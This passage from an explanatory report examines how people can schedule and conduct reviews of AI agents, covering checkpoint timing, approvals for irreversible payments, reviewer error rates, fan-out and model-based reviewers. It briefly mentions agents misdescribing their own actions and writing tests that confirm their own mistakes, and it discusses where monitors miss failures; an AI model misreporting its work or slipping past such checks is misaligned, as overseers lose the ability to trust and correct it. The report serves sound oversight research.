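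This is good evidence that waiting until the end to check can waste time, but the saving may differ in ordinary work. Every trial in the main comparison seems to have contained an error. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks would only slow those down. On the other hand, if each step is equally likely to go wrong, the first error is more likely to come early, where checks help most.

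Most of the time saved was time people would have spent waiting for the agent. On average, the agent's work took up 78% of each trial, and people spent only 54 seconds confirming results and diagnosing errors. Someone who does other work while the agent runs may care more about avoiding an extra interruption than about finishing 36 seconds sooner. The model leaves out the time it takes them to remember what they were doing before the agent interrupted them.

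The exact position of the checks seems to matter less than their number. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, far too few or far too many checks wasted time, but random checks at the best frequency took only slightly longer than their calculated schedule. So an operator who can roughly estimate the error rate doesn't need to calculate the schedule.

The operator could start with a cautious estimate of the agent's accuracy and revise it as she reviews its work. One participant compared the agent to an employee he didn't fully trust yet, whose intermediate work he would want to see until the employee had got several tasks right. Zhou and colleagues suggest a formula that takes a similar approach. Suppose the operator first assumes that the agent gets 70% of steps right, and gives this guess the weight of ten observed steps. If the next 20 steps are all correct, her estimate rises to 27 out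 of 30, or 90%, and she can leave longer gaps between reviews. The experiment with people didn't test revising the estimate, because the agent's assumed accuracy stayed the same.

### Should the gaps grow as the work proceeds?

Luo and Ding (2026) reach similar advice in a different way in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. In their model, an agent builds something in a fixed number of steps, such as the paragraphs of a report, and a person can review it only a few times. They prove that the gaps before each review should never shrink as the work proceeds. The proof mainly assumes that the expected error in a new step depends only on how many steps the agent has taken since the last review, and that each review takes more effort than the one before because the person has to read a longer draft.

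Swapping two gaps shows why this works. Suppose the operator reviews a report after paragraphs 4 and 6, so the gaps are four paragraphs and two. If she reviews after paragraphs 2 and 6 instead, the agent works unsupervised for the same two stretches in the opposite order, so the expected error is the same. But the first review now covers two paragraphs instead of four, so she has less to read. The same swap improves any schedule in which a longer gap comes before a shorter one.

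Luo and Ding also suggest that early reviews help because they show the agent what the person wants before it has gone far in the wrong direction. That is plausible, but their proof doesn't depend on it, because they assume that a review at step 2 improves the following steps exactly as much as a review at step 20. If reviews took no effort, the gaps between them in the model would be nearly equal. On this argument, an operator who reads only what has changed since her last review has little reason to make the later gaps longer.

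Reviews should sometimes become more frequent as a task goes on. One reason is that later reviews may take less work. An early draft of a computer program may be hard to judge because it doesn't run yet, while automatic tests can check most of the finished version. Another reason is that the last steps may be the riskiest, as when an agent spends a day reading documents and then starts paying claims.

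When longer drafts take enough extra effort to read, the model's best schedule is a review after each of the first few steps and none after that. This is because the model counts an error in the last step as no worse than one in the first. That schedule would be impractical for an insurer handling claims. Luo and Ding suggest adding a final review, which would usually be sensible.

Researchers tested six review schedules on two ten-step tasks. In one, an agent wrote the "related work" section for each of 40 research papers. In the other, it built ten web pages. A language model with access to the real section or a description of the intended page reviewed the work, and a separate call to a language model scored the results from 1 to 10.

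| Reviews after steps | Related work, score | Related work, text read (tokens) | Web pages, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

Three reviews were clearly better than none. For the related-work sections, their timing made almost no difference to quality, since the scores differ by no more than their margins of error, but late reviews required much more reading. For the web pages, three reviews at the very start or near the end led to worse results than three spread through the first half or the whole task.

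These results only weakly support growing gaps in particular. The schedule with reviews after steps 2, 5 and 8 also follows the rule, since its gaps are two, three and three, and so does the one with reviews after steps 1, 2 and 3. Only the last schedule breaks it, by leaving the agent alone for seven of the ten steps. The web-page experiment therefore suggests that an operator shouldn't wait that long for the first review, but it doesn't show whether growing gaps are better than equal ones. On those pages, the nearly equal gaps scored higher than one of the two schedules with growing gaps.

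### Letting each check set the next gap

In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) developed a review schedule that can change depending on what the reviewer finds, unlike one fixed in advance. The agents under review fix software, and the reviewer is another language model, which reads the agent's recent steps and gives advice.

The researchers first tested reviews at fixed intervals. Working alone, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fixed 145 of 300 real bugs in open-source software and failed on the other 155. The researchers then reran it on all 300, with the stronger GPT-5.2 reviewing its work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Of the bugs the agent had failed to fix alone, it fixed 23.87% with a review every three steps and 14.19% with a review every 15. Of the bugs it had fixed alone, it fixed at least 88.28% again at every interval.

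The 14.19% figure for the first group overstates the benefit of checking every 15 steps, because an agent doesn't always get the same result twice. It would have solved some of those 155 tasks on a second try without any reviewer, and it would have failed on some of the 145. The comparison between intervals is more trustworthy, because both figures come from second attempts at the same tasks. The agent solved 37 of them when checked every three steps and 22 when checked every 15.

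The researchers conclude that an agent needs frequent checks when it is in trouble and few when it is doing well. An operator can't know in advance which tasks the agent will fail, so Cadence uses the result of each check to decide when the next one happens. The first check comes after five steps. If the agent is on track or has made only a minor slip, the reviewer gives advice and the gap before the next check grows by two steps, up to 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the reviewer rejects its next step, has it try again, and resets the gap to five.

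The main tests used a weaker agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It solved 17% of the tasks alone and 42.33% with Cadence.

| Can the reviewer reject a step? | Schedule | Tasks solved | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Every 5 steps | 34.00% | 10.1 |
| Yes | Every 3 steps | 45.67% | 12.5 |
| Yes | Every 5 steps | 42.00% | 8.0 |
| Yes | Every 7 steps | 33.33% | 5.1 |
| Yes | Adaptive (Cadence) | 42.33% | 5.9 |

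The agent solved about as many tasks on the adaptive schedule as it did with a check every five steps, and it needed roughly a quarter fewer checks. The ordinary monitor in the first row also checked every five steps but did much worse, so most of Cadence's advantage over that monitor seems to come from its different way of intervening, which includes the power to reject a step. An operator who finds a serious error should therefore stop the agent before its next step, rather than leave a comment for it to consider later.

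With the adaptive schedule, the agent solved nine percentage points more than with a check every seven steps, and it needed only slightly more checks. Part of that difference may come from starting earlier, because the agent solved only 36% when the researchers started the adaptive schedule at seven steps instead of five. They didn't test a schedule whose gaps grow by two steps each time regardless of what the reviewer finds, so it isn't clear how much reacting to errors contributed.

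Agents solved the most tasks when they were checked every three steps, though the lead over the adaptive schedule could be due to chance (p = 0.24). They solved ten more of the 300 tasks, but needed about 6.5 more checks per task, or nearly 2,000 in total. Those extra checks are fairly inexpensive when the reviewer is a model, but would be a poor use of a person's time. If each check took five minutes, a person would spend about 16 hours for each additional bug fixed.

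Better agents gained less from review. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, Cadence raised the share of solved tasks from 48.33% to 53%. The simple monitor that checked every three steps had done at least as well with the same two models, solving at least 165 of 300 tasks (55%) across the two groups. Current agents are stronger than any of these, so reviews on tasks like this would probably find less to correct. The reviewer was also a newer and probably more capable model than the agents, and some of the gain may come from its own ideas about how to fix the bug, which a human operator who knows less about the software than the agent couldn't provide.

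### Checks before actions that nobody can undo

An operator can also review an agent whenever it is about to change something outside its own work. In the simulated software company where an agent waited in vain for a reply, the agent took 98 actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that only two, renaming its account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside its own work. If those two had required approval, the operator could have caught the first mistake before it happened, and would have had two decisions to make instead of 98. With so few requests, she would also be more likely to read them.

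A saved copy of the agent's work can't replace this kind of check. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier point may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary software often prevents this by recognising a duplicate request. But an agent's model writes a new request each time, so the second may not match the first. If the insurer's agent has paid the factory £40,000 for "flood damage" and an operator then restores it to the step before the payment, it might pay another £40,000 for "water damage to premises".

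The software around the agent should enforce these checks, because an agent that has to decide when to ask may not recognise that an action is risky. The software should also show the operator the actual payment, since the agent may describe it wrongly, as it did with the hotel dates.

These checks come too late to prevent rework. If the agent entered the wrong flood date early on, the operator can still stop the payment, but the agent will have to redo most of the claim. The operator also has to notice the error in a finished file that looks convincing.

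Automatic alarms for suspicious behaviour can catch some problems between planned checks. LivePlan, one of the monitors that Wang, Ye and colleagues compared with Cadence, flags patterns such as an agent repeating the same action. Of the 152 tasks that failed under LivePlan in one of their tests, 35 never set off an alarm. In those cases the agent had typically changed the wrong part of the program, fixed it incorrectly or fixed only part of the problem, while its actions looked normal. An operator can check sooner when an alarm goes off, but the lack of an alarm isn't a good reason to skip a planned check.

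A check before the agent hands in its work is worth adding to any schedule. In 23 of the failures that Wang, Ye and colleagues analysed, the agent finished before its first check was due. This happened only with an agent that could take several actions in one step, so a schedule that counted individual actions would have caught some of these runs earlier.

### Comparing schedules on one claim

Suppose the insurer's agent needs 60 steps to settle the flooded factory's claim, and the operator is willing to check it six times. With equal gaps, she checks after every ten steps. With Cadence's rule, if she finds nothing serious, she checks after steps 5, 12, 21, 32, 45 and 60. So when a run goes well, the adaptive schedule also has growing gaps.

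If the agent misreads the date of the flood at step 3, she finds the error at step 5 with growing gaps between reviews and at step 10 with equal ones. If the error happens at step 11, she finds it at step 12 with growing gaps and at step 20 with equal ones. The median error began at about step 11 in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. Growing gaps are slower at catching some later errors, however. She finds an error made at step 46 at step 60 with growing gaps and at step 50 with equal ones.

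If errors are equally likely at every step, equal gaps between reviews are slightly better, because an average of five steps pass before an error is reviewed, compared with 5.6 for growing gaps. Growing gaps are worthwhile if errors tend to come early, if later reviews take longer, or if the first few checks give the operator good reason to trust the agent on this claim. At least one of these is usually true when a claim's plan and basic facts come first.

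The adaptive rule adds some protection when that trust turns out to be mistaken. If the operator finds a serious error at step 21, she checks again after steps 26, 33, 42, 53 and 60. She makes eight checks instead of six, and the two extra ones come after she has found the error. But she can't know in advance how many checks she will make, which is awkward if she has other work to do.

A reasonable plan would be to check the date of loss and the outline of the claim after about five steps, follow the adaptive rule from there, and require approval for every payment and every letter to the customer. If the same agent has settled 50 similar claims correctly, she could wait longer before the first check. She should still require the approvals, because a wrong payment would be just as hard to recover, even if the agent's good record makes one less likely.

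### Runs that last for days

The schedules above are measured in steps, but an operator who leaves an agent running for two days has to schedule reviews by time. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and the agent makes one fatal error every six hours on average, which is a rough estimate for a strong model based on METR's tests. If an hour of the agent's wasted work matters as much as an hour of the operator's time, the square-root rule gives a review about every 1.7 hours, or 28 reviews in 48 hours. If it matters only a tenth as much, because nobody is waiting for the result, the rule gives a review about every 5.5 hours, or nine in total. Messier work would need more frequent reviews.

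No published study seems to have tested whether gaps like these work when a person reviews a run that lasts for days. Zhou and colleagues' participants supervised tasks that took about four minutes. The reviewers in Luo and Ding's experiments and the tests of Cadence were models, so those results don't show how sleep, boredom or forgetting the task would affect a human reviewer.

Human reviewers may need shorter gaps between reviews than the formula gives, though nobody has measured how much shorter. A reviewer who comes back after eight hours may face hundreds of steps. She may read only the agent's summary, or miss errors that she would have caught in a shorter piece of work. She may also be reluctant to throw away a day's progress, even when the plan behind it is wrong.

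A company that already runs agents for days could test how often a person should review them. It could take a few dozen similar projects and randomly assign each one to be reviewed every two hours of the working day, once a day or only at the end. Every group would have the same approvals for risky actions. The company would need to record how long the reviews took and have experts judge the finished work without knowing which group it came from. It could also plant a few known errors early in some of the projects to measure how long each schedule takes to find them.

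In the meantime, nights are probably best for work the agent can safely throw away. The operator could review the plan in the afternoon, let the agent read documents and prepare drafts overnight, and have the software block anything from leaving the company until she has looked at it.

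## What does it cost to review AI agents, and how many can one person supervise?

A person supervising full-time could probably oversee between four and ten AI agents on work like the flooded factory claim, and fewer if the agents write faster than the person can read. That range comes from a calculation, not an experiment. Researchers have found that people miss many errors when they review agents' work.

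Suppose the claims supervisor now reviews agents instead of handlers. He has to read their work and, each time he switches to a different agent, remember what it was doing. An agent that needs his approval is idle until he gets to it. When he finds an error, he has to explain it or fix it, then read the result again. He will also overlook some errors, which the insurer will pay for later. Those errors don't appear on his timesheet, so a company that counts only hours will underestimate the cost of a careless reviewer.

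### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements of reading and delay come from software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

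| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI wasn't the only cause, and the main estimate of its own effect is a factor of 1.46. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The pull requests were also longer. If their sizes all grew as much as the median did, each reviewer had about three and a half times as many lines to review.

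The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment. So careful review continued but didn't keep up with the amount of work. By a rough calculation from these shares, the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

Waiting times also grew. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among all pull requests that received a reviewer's comment, the slowest tenth at first took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all the company's pull requests fell sooner because more of them skipped human review.

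The reduced scrutiny did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is fairly good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence about errors that take months to surface, such as a security hole or a design that makes later changes harder.

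The company had also put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, so its reviewers probably faced a sharper increase than most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. But that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

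The review rate fell below 30% among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI-written pull requests were detected in the data, so agents can't explain all of the difference between this group and everyone else.

### How well do people review?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic programming skills supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code on two tasks. It made an error that the automatic tests caught on another two, and an error that the tests missed on the other two. The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

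People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the errors they missed, so an employer can't rely on reviewers to say when they need a second opinion.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so five more minutes of reading would not necessarily have caught the other errors. Still, the figures give an idea of how much time thorough review takes, even for a single function, which is a small piece of a program.

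Skill at the work seems to matter more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who regularly used AI agents did no better than people who didn't. The insurer should therefore choose reviewers who know claims well, even if they are new to AI.

Performance also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after people saw how their first three solutions had done. Everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, an employer could easily give similar feedback by planting a few errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

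Interviews give a better idea of where reviewers' time goes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and mostly reviewed the finished code. They found it slower to read than their own, and one said it was like reading somebody else's handwriting. Another spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size.

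When an agent corrected a mistake, the developers felt they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. A reviewer who does this will read all of it 1.5 times on average if each version has a one-in-three chance of needing a correction, and twice if the chance is one in two.

Developers kept the reading manageable by giving agents small tasks. Some also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which would have missed every hidden error in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. But one developer read every line of code that would go into a larger system. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype, which seems sensible because an error in a prototype usually does little harm.

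The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. Better agents leave fewer errors to fix, but reviewers still have to read code they didn't write.

### Do approval requests wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that people who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and that people who rely on automation for long periods lose the skills they need to judge it. They review other research and present no measurements of their own. The point about skills is plausible because people forget complex tasks they don't practise. For example, a supervisor who only approves claims may eventually struggle to settle one.

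The evidence that approving requests wears people down is mixed. Claude Code's users approve requests at a high rate, but this may not be due to fatigue, since most of the requests were probably harmless. The software company's reviewers approved twice as many pull requests without comment, which may be a sign of fatigue, but they also had twice as many to review. Other findings suggest that people keep paying attention. At that company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same author, and people were about as likely to review them. Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt it more often than new users do.

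In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people seem to have relaxed after a success. They fixed the error in 12 of 24 cases when a task with a hidden error came straight after one with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The drop is large, but only six people contributed those 11 cases. People did better in the second half of the session than in the first, so they don't seem to have been getting tired, though six tasks are hardly comparable to a day of approvals.

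Complacency and tiredness need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who has learned, correctly, that almost every request is harmless. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and slowing them down at important moments. Asking for approval less often should help with both problems, which is another reason to require it only for payments and letters to customers.

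A company could test this by giving one group 20 requests a day to review and another group 200, with the same proportion of harmful requests planted in each queue. If the group with 200 caught a smaller share of the harmful requests, the number of requests would be the likely cause.

### Choosing which work a person reads

An operator can also save time by reading only the work most likely to be wrong. The agent could refer the cases it is least sure about to the operator, as a handler does when she asks her supervisor for help. How much time this saves depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts its mistakes.

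Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about medical records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and said how confident it was. Under the policy they tested, a clinician reviews every answer below a chosen level of confidence, and the rest go through unread. If a share s of answers goes to review, the agent gets a share a of the others right, and the reviewer gets a share h of the reviewed ones right, the overall reliability is

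(1 − s)a + sh

The researchers used half of the questions to choose each system's confidence threshold and the other half to test it. A system passed if they could be 95% confident that its reliability was at least 76%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
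| Accuracy on answers nobody reviewed (calculated) | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it would still pass | 80.5% | 67.7% |

On the 375 test questions, a person would have to review 147 of GPT-5.4's answers and 111 of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 needs less review because its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more reliably. Across all 16 systems, the quality of this separation was almost unrelated to accuracy. An operator who picks an agent by accuracy alone could therefore have to review a third more answers.

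Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons like this are noisy. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence better predicted its mistakes, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of answers and MiniMax on 33.9%. The nearest threshold available for Qwen gave much more reliability than the target required, so more answers had to be reviewed. That doesn't explain the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5 had higher estimated reliability and still needed less review.

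The bigger weakness is that no clinician reviewed any answers for this analysis; the researchers assumed reviewers would get 90% of them right. That may be too optimistic, given how many hidden errors people missed in the programming experiment, but a clinician who knows the agent was unsure might look harder. Sonnet 5 could pass with considerably worse reviewers than GPT-5.4 could.

A reliability of 76% would be far too low for an insurer's payments. When the researchers raised the target to 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of its answers. This is mostly because their method aims five points above the target, and the assumed reviewers could achieve at most 90%. An operator who wants higher reliability than that needs better reviewers or better agents, not just more review.

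### How many agents can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of agents or robots that one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), who studied people supervising robots, gave a simple way to estimate it:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot can work acceptably before it needs a person again. Attention time is how long the person then spends on it. If each robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the person can attend to four others during those 20 minutes, and so can supervise five robots in total.

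The worked example for the flooded factory had a 15-minute review about every 2.2 hours. At that rate, the supervisor could look after about ten agents, but he would be reviewing every minute of the day, and the 15 minutes would have to include remembering what each agent was doing. If switching between ten different claims added five minutes to each review (a made-up figure), his fan-out would fall to just under eight. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had one agent each, so we can't use their results to estimate how long switching takes.

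Repairs could much further reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. In the worked example, checks and errors together take 0.22 hours of the supervisor's time for each hour of an agent's work, and about half of that goes to repairs. If he does all the repairs himself, he can keep up with only about 4.5 agents (1 divided by 0.22). If the agents redo their own work and he only points out the errors, he can supervise closer to ten.

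Zhou and colleagues' experiment happens to give the same lower figure. The agent's work took up 78% of each trial, so someone who could switch instantly between such agents could supervise about 4.5 of them. The number is probably higher for ordinary work, where errors are less common.

The formula also assumes that agents need the supervisor one at a time. In practice, three may need him at once and then none for an hour. If requests arrive at random and each takes him 15 minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 8 minutes when he is busy half the time, 30 minutes at 80%, and 68 minutes at 90%. Idle agents cost much less than idle handlers, so he can let them wait longer, unless a customer is waiting too.

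### When reading takes longer as the agent does more

It may seem that the supervisor could look after any number of agents if they became reliable enough to work alone for days. That would be true if a review always took 15 minutes. But if he has to read everything, a longer run takes longer to review. Suppose a review takes a fixed share b of the run it covers. A run of T hours then needs bT hours of attention, and the fan-out is

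T/(bT) + 1 = 1/b + 1

If review time is proportional to the length of an agent's run, run length doesn't affect how many agents one person can supervise. When reviewing takes a tenth as long as the work itself, the limit is 11 agents, whether the reviews are hourly or weekly. When it takes a quarter as long, the limit is five. Any fixed time per review, such as finding the file, lowers the limit further.

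When agents get faster, one person can supervise fewer of them. If a new model does the same work in half the time and the supervisor reads no faster, b doubles from 10% to 20%, and his maximum falls from 11 agents to six. He still reviews about as much work as before, but from fewer agents. A company should therefore measure how much work each reviewer can check properly in an hour, because the number of agents can be misleading.

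For some work, one person may be able to supervise only about one agent. People in the programming experiment needed 10.8 minutes to get a flawed function right, including the time to give the agent its instructions, and an agent can probably write such a function in a minute or two. Someone who checked every function that thoroughly would struggle to keep up with even one agent.

A supervisor can get past this limit by making the work quicker to check or by reading less of it. The insurer could have its agent put the date of loss, the policy limit and the excess at the top of each file, with links to the source documents. The supervisor could check those in two minutes and read the rest only for large claims. He would miss some errors in the parts he skipped, so he should occasionally read a whole file to find out how many.

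### How this differs from managing people

The number of agents one person can supervise, like a manager's span of control, depends on how much attention the supervisor has and how much each agent needs. It also depends on the cases that need review reaching the supervisor, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't send its answer for review, just as an employee won't ask about a rule she thinks she understands.

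A manager may still be able to supervise far fewer agents than people. The manager in the earlier example had 19 hours a week for his team, enough for 12 experienced handlers. Reviewing an agent every 2.2 hours over a 40-hour week would take 4.5 of those hours, so he would have time for about four agents, or two if he also did the repairs. Most of this difference comes from the type of work, since a handler working on the flooded factory would need as many checks as an agent. But an agent could also keep working after the handler goes home at five. If it ran day and night on the same review schedule, its reviews would take nearly 19 hours a week, leaving the manager no time for anyone else.

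Managers can also expect to supervise more people as their workers learn. But an agent whose model stays the same will need as much attention next month as this month, unless the supervisor improves the notes it loads.

Copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes, while ten human handlers are likely to misunderstand different things. If the supervisor finds that one agent has misread the excess rule, he should check the other nine for the same error straight away. He may have more errors to fix than he would with people, but he can find them faster because he knows what to look for.

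Agents also save their supervisor some of a manager's work. They don't need pay decisions or yearly reviews, and the supervisor can read one agent's work far more often than another's without hurting anyone's feelings.

### Letting another model review first

The software company dealt with its growing backlog mainly by letting automated tools review the code. An insurer could do the same. Suppose its agents produce 100 files, 20 of which contain an error. A reviewing model flags 15 of the 20 bad files and mistakenly flags 8 of the 80 good ones. The supervisor then reads 23 files instead of 100, but misses the five bad files that the model didn't flag.

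Five errors may not be a lot, since he would probably miss some even if he read all 100 files himself. A specific warning could also help him better review the files he does read. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified faulty code when a failed test pointed to the problem.

Review by a model is probably much cheaper than review by a person. By April 2026, the software company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 for each pull request. Even if reviewing a change with a model cost as much as writing it with one, the review would probably cost less than half an hour of an engineer's pay.

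The saving depends on the reviewing model catching errors that the worker model missed. In the tests of Cadence, the adaptive review schedule, the reviewer was probably more capable than the agents, but someone whose agents already run on the best model can't get a more capable reviewer.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker may have the same blind spots. By a calculation from Jiang and Colditz's figures, when one of two agents using the same model got a task wrong, the other was also wrong about 68% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 30%, the agents' overall error rate.

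So a second copy that redid the task would have got the right answer in only about a third of the cases where the first copy failed. Comparing their answers might reveal more errors, because two wrong answers can differ. A copy that reviewed the finished work instead of redoing it may also spot mistakes it would have made itself. But the figures are a good reason not to treat two copies of a model as two independent opinions.

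In the example of the 100 files, suppose the insurer adds a second reviewing model that also misses a quarter of errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, only one or two of the remaining five errors will get through. If it misses exactly the same errors, all five will get through, and the insurer will be more confident in the files than it should be.

Tests that an agent writes for its own work have the same weakness. If the agent misreads a £250 excess as £500, it may write a test that checks for £500, and its incorrect letter will pass. It would be better for the insurer to use a simple program that compares the figure with the policy database, since the program won't repeat the agent's misreading.

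A plain text search can find some failures without review by a person or a model. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who read only the answers might have taken these cases for ordinary mistakes.

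Using a reviewing model from another developer should help, though the two models may still share some errors because models learn from much of the same text. The reviewing model should also receive the original documents, because it can't find a wrong flood date from the worker's summary alone.

A person still needs to check some of the files the reviewing model passes, because otherwise nobody will find out what it misses. If the supervisor reads 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds no errors, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the passed files contain an error he would have noticed. At 15 minutes each, that would take 25 hours. He could spread the reading over a few months and start again whenever the insurer changes either model.
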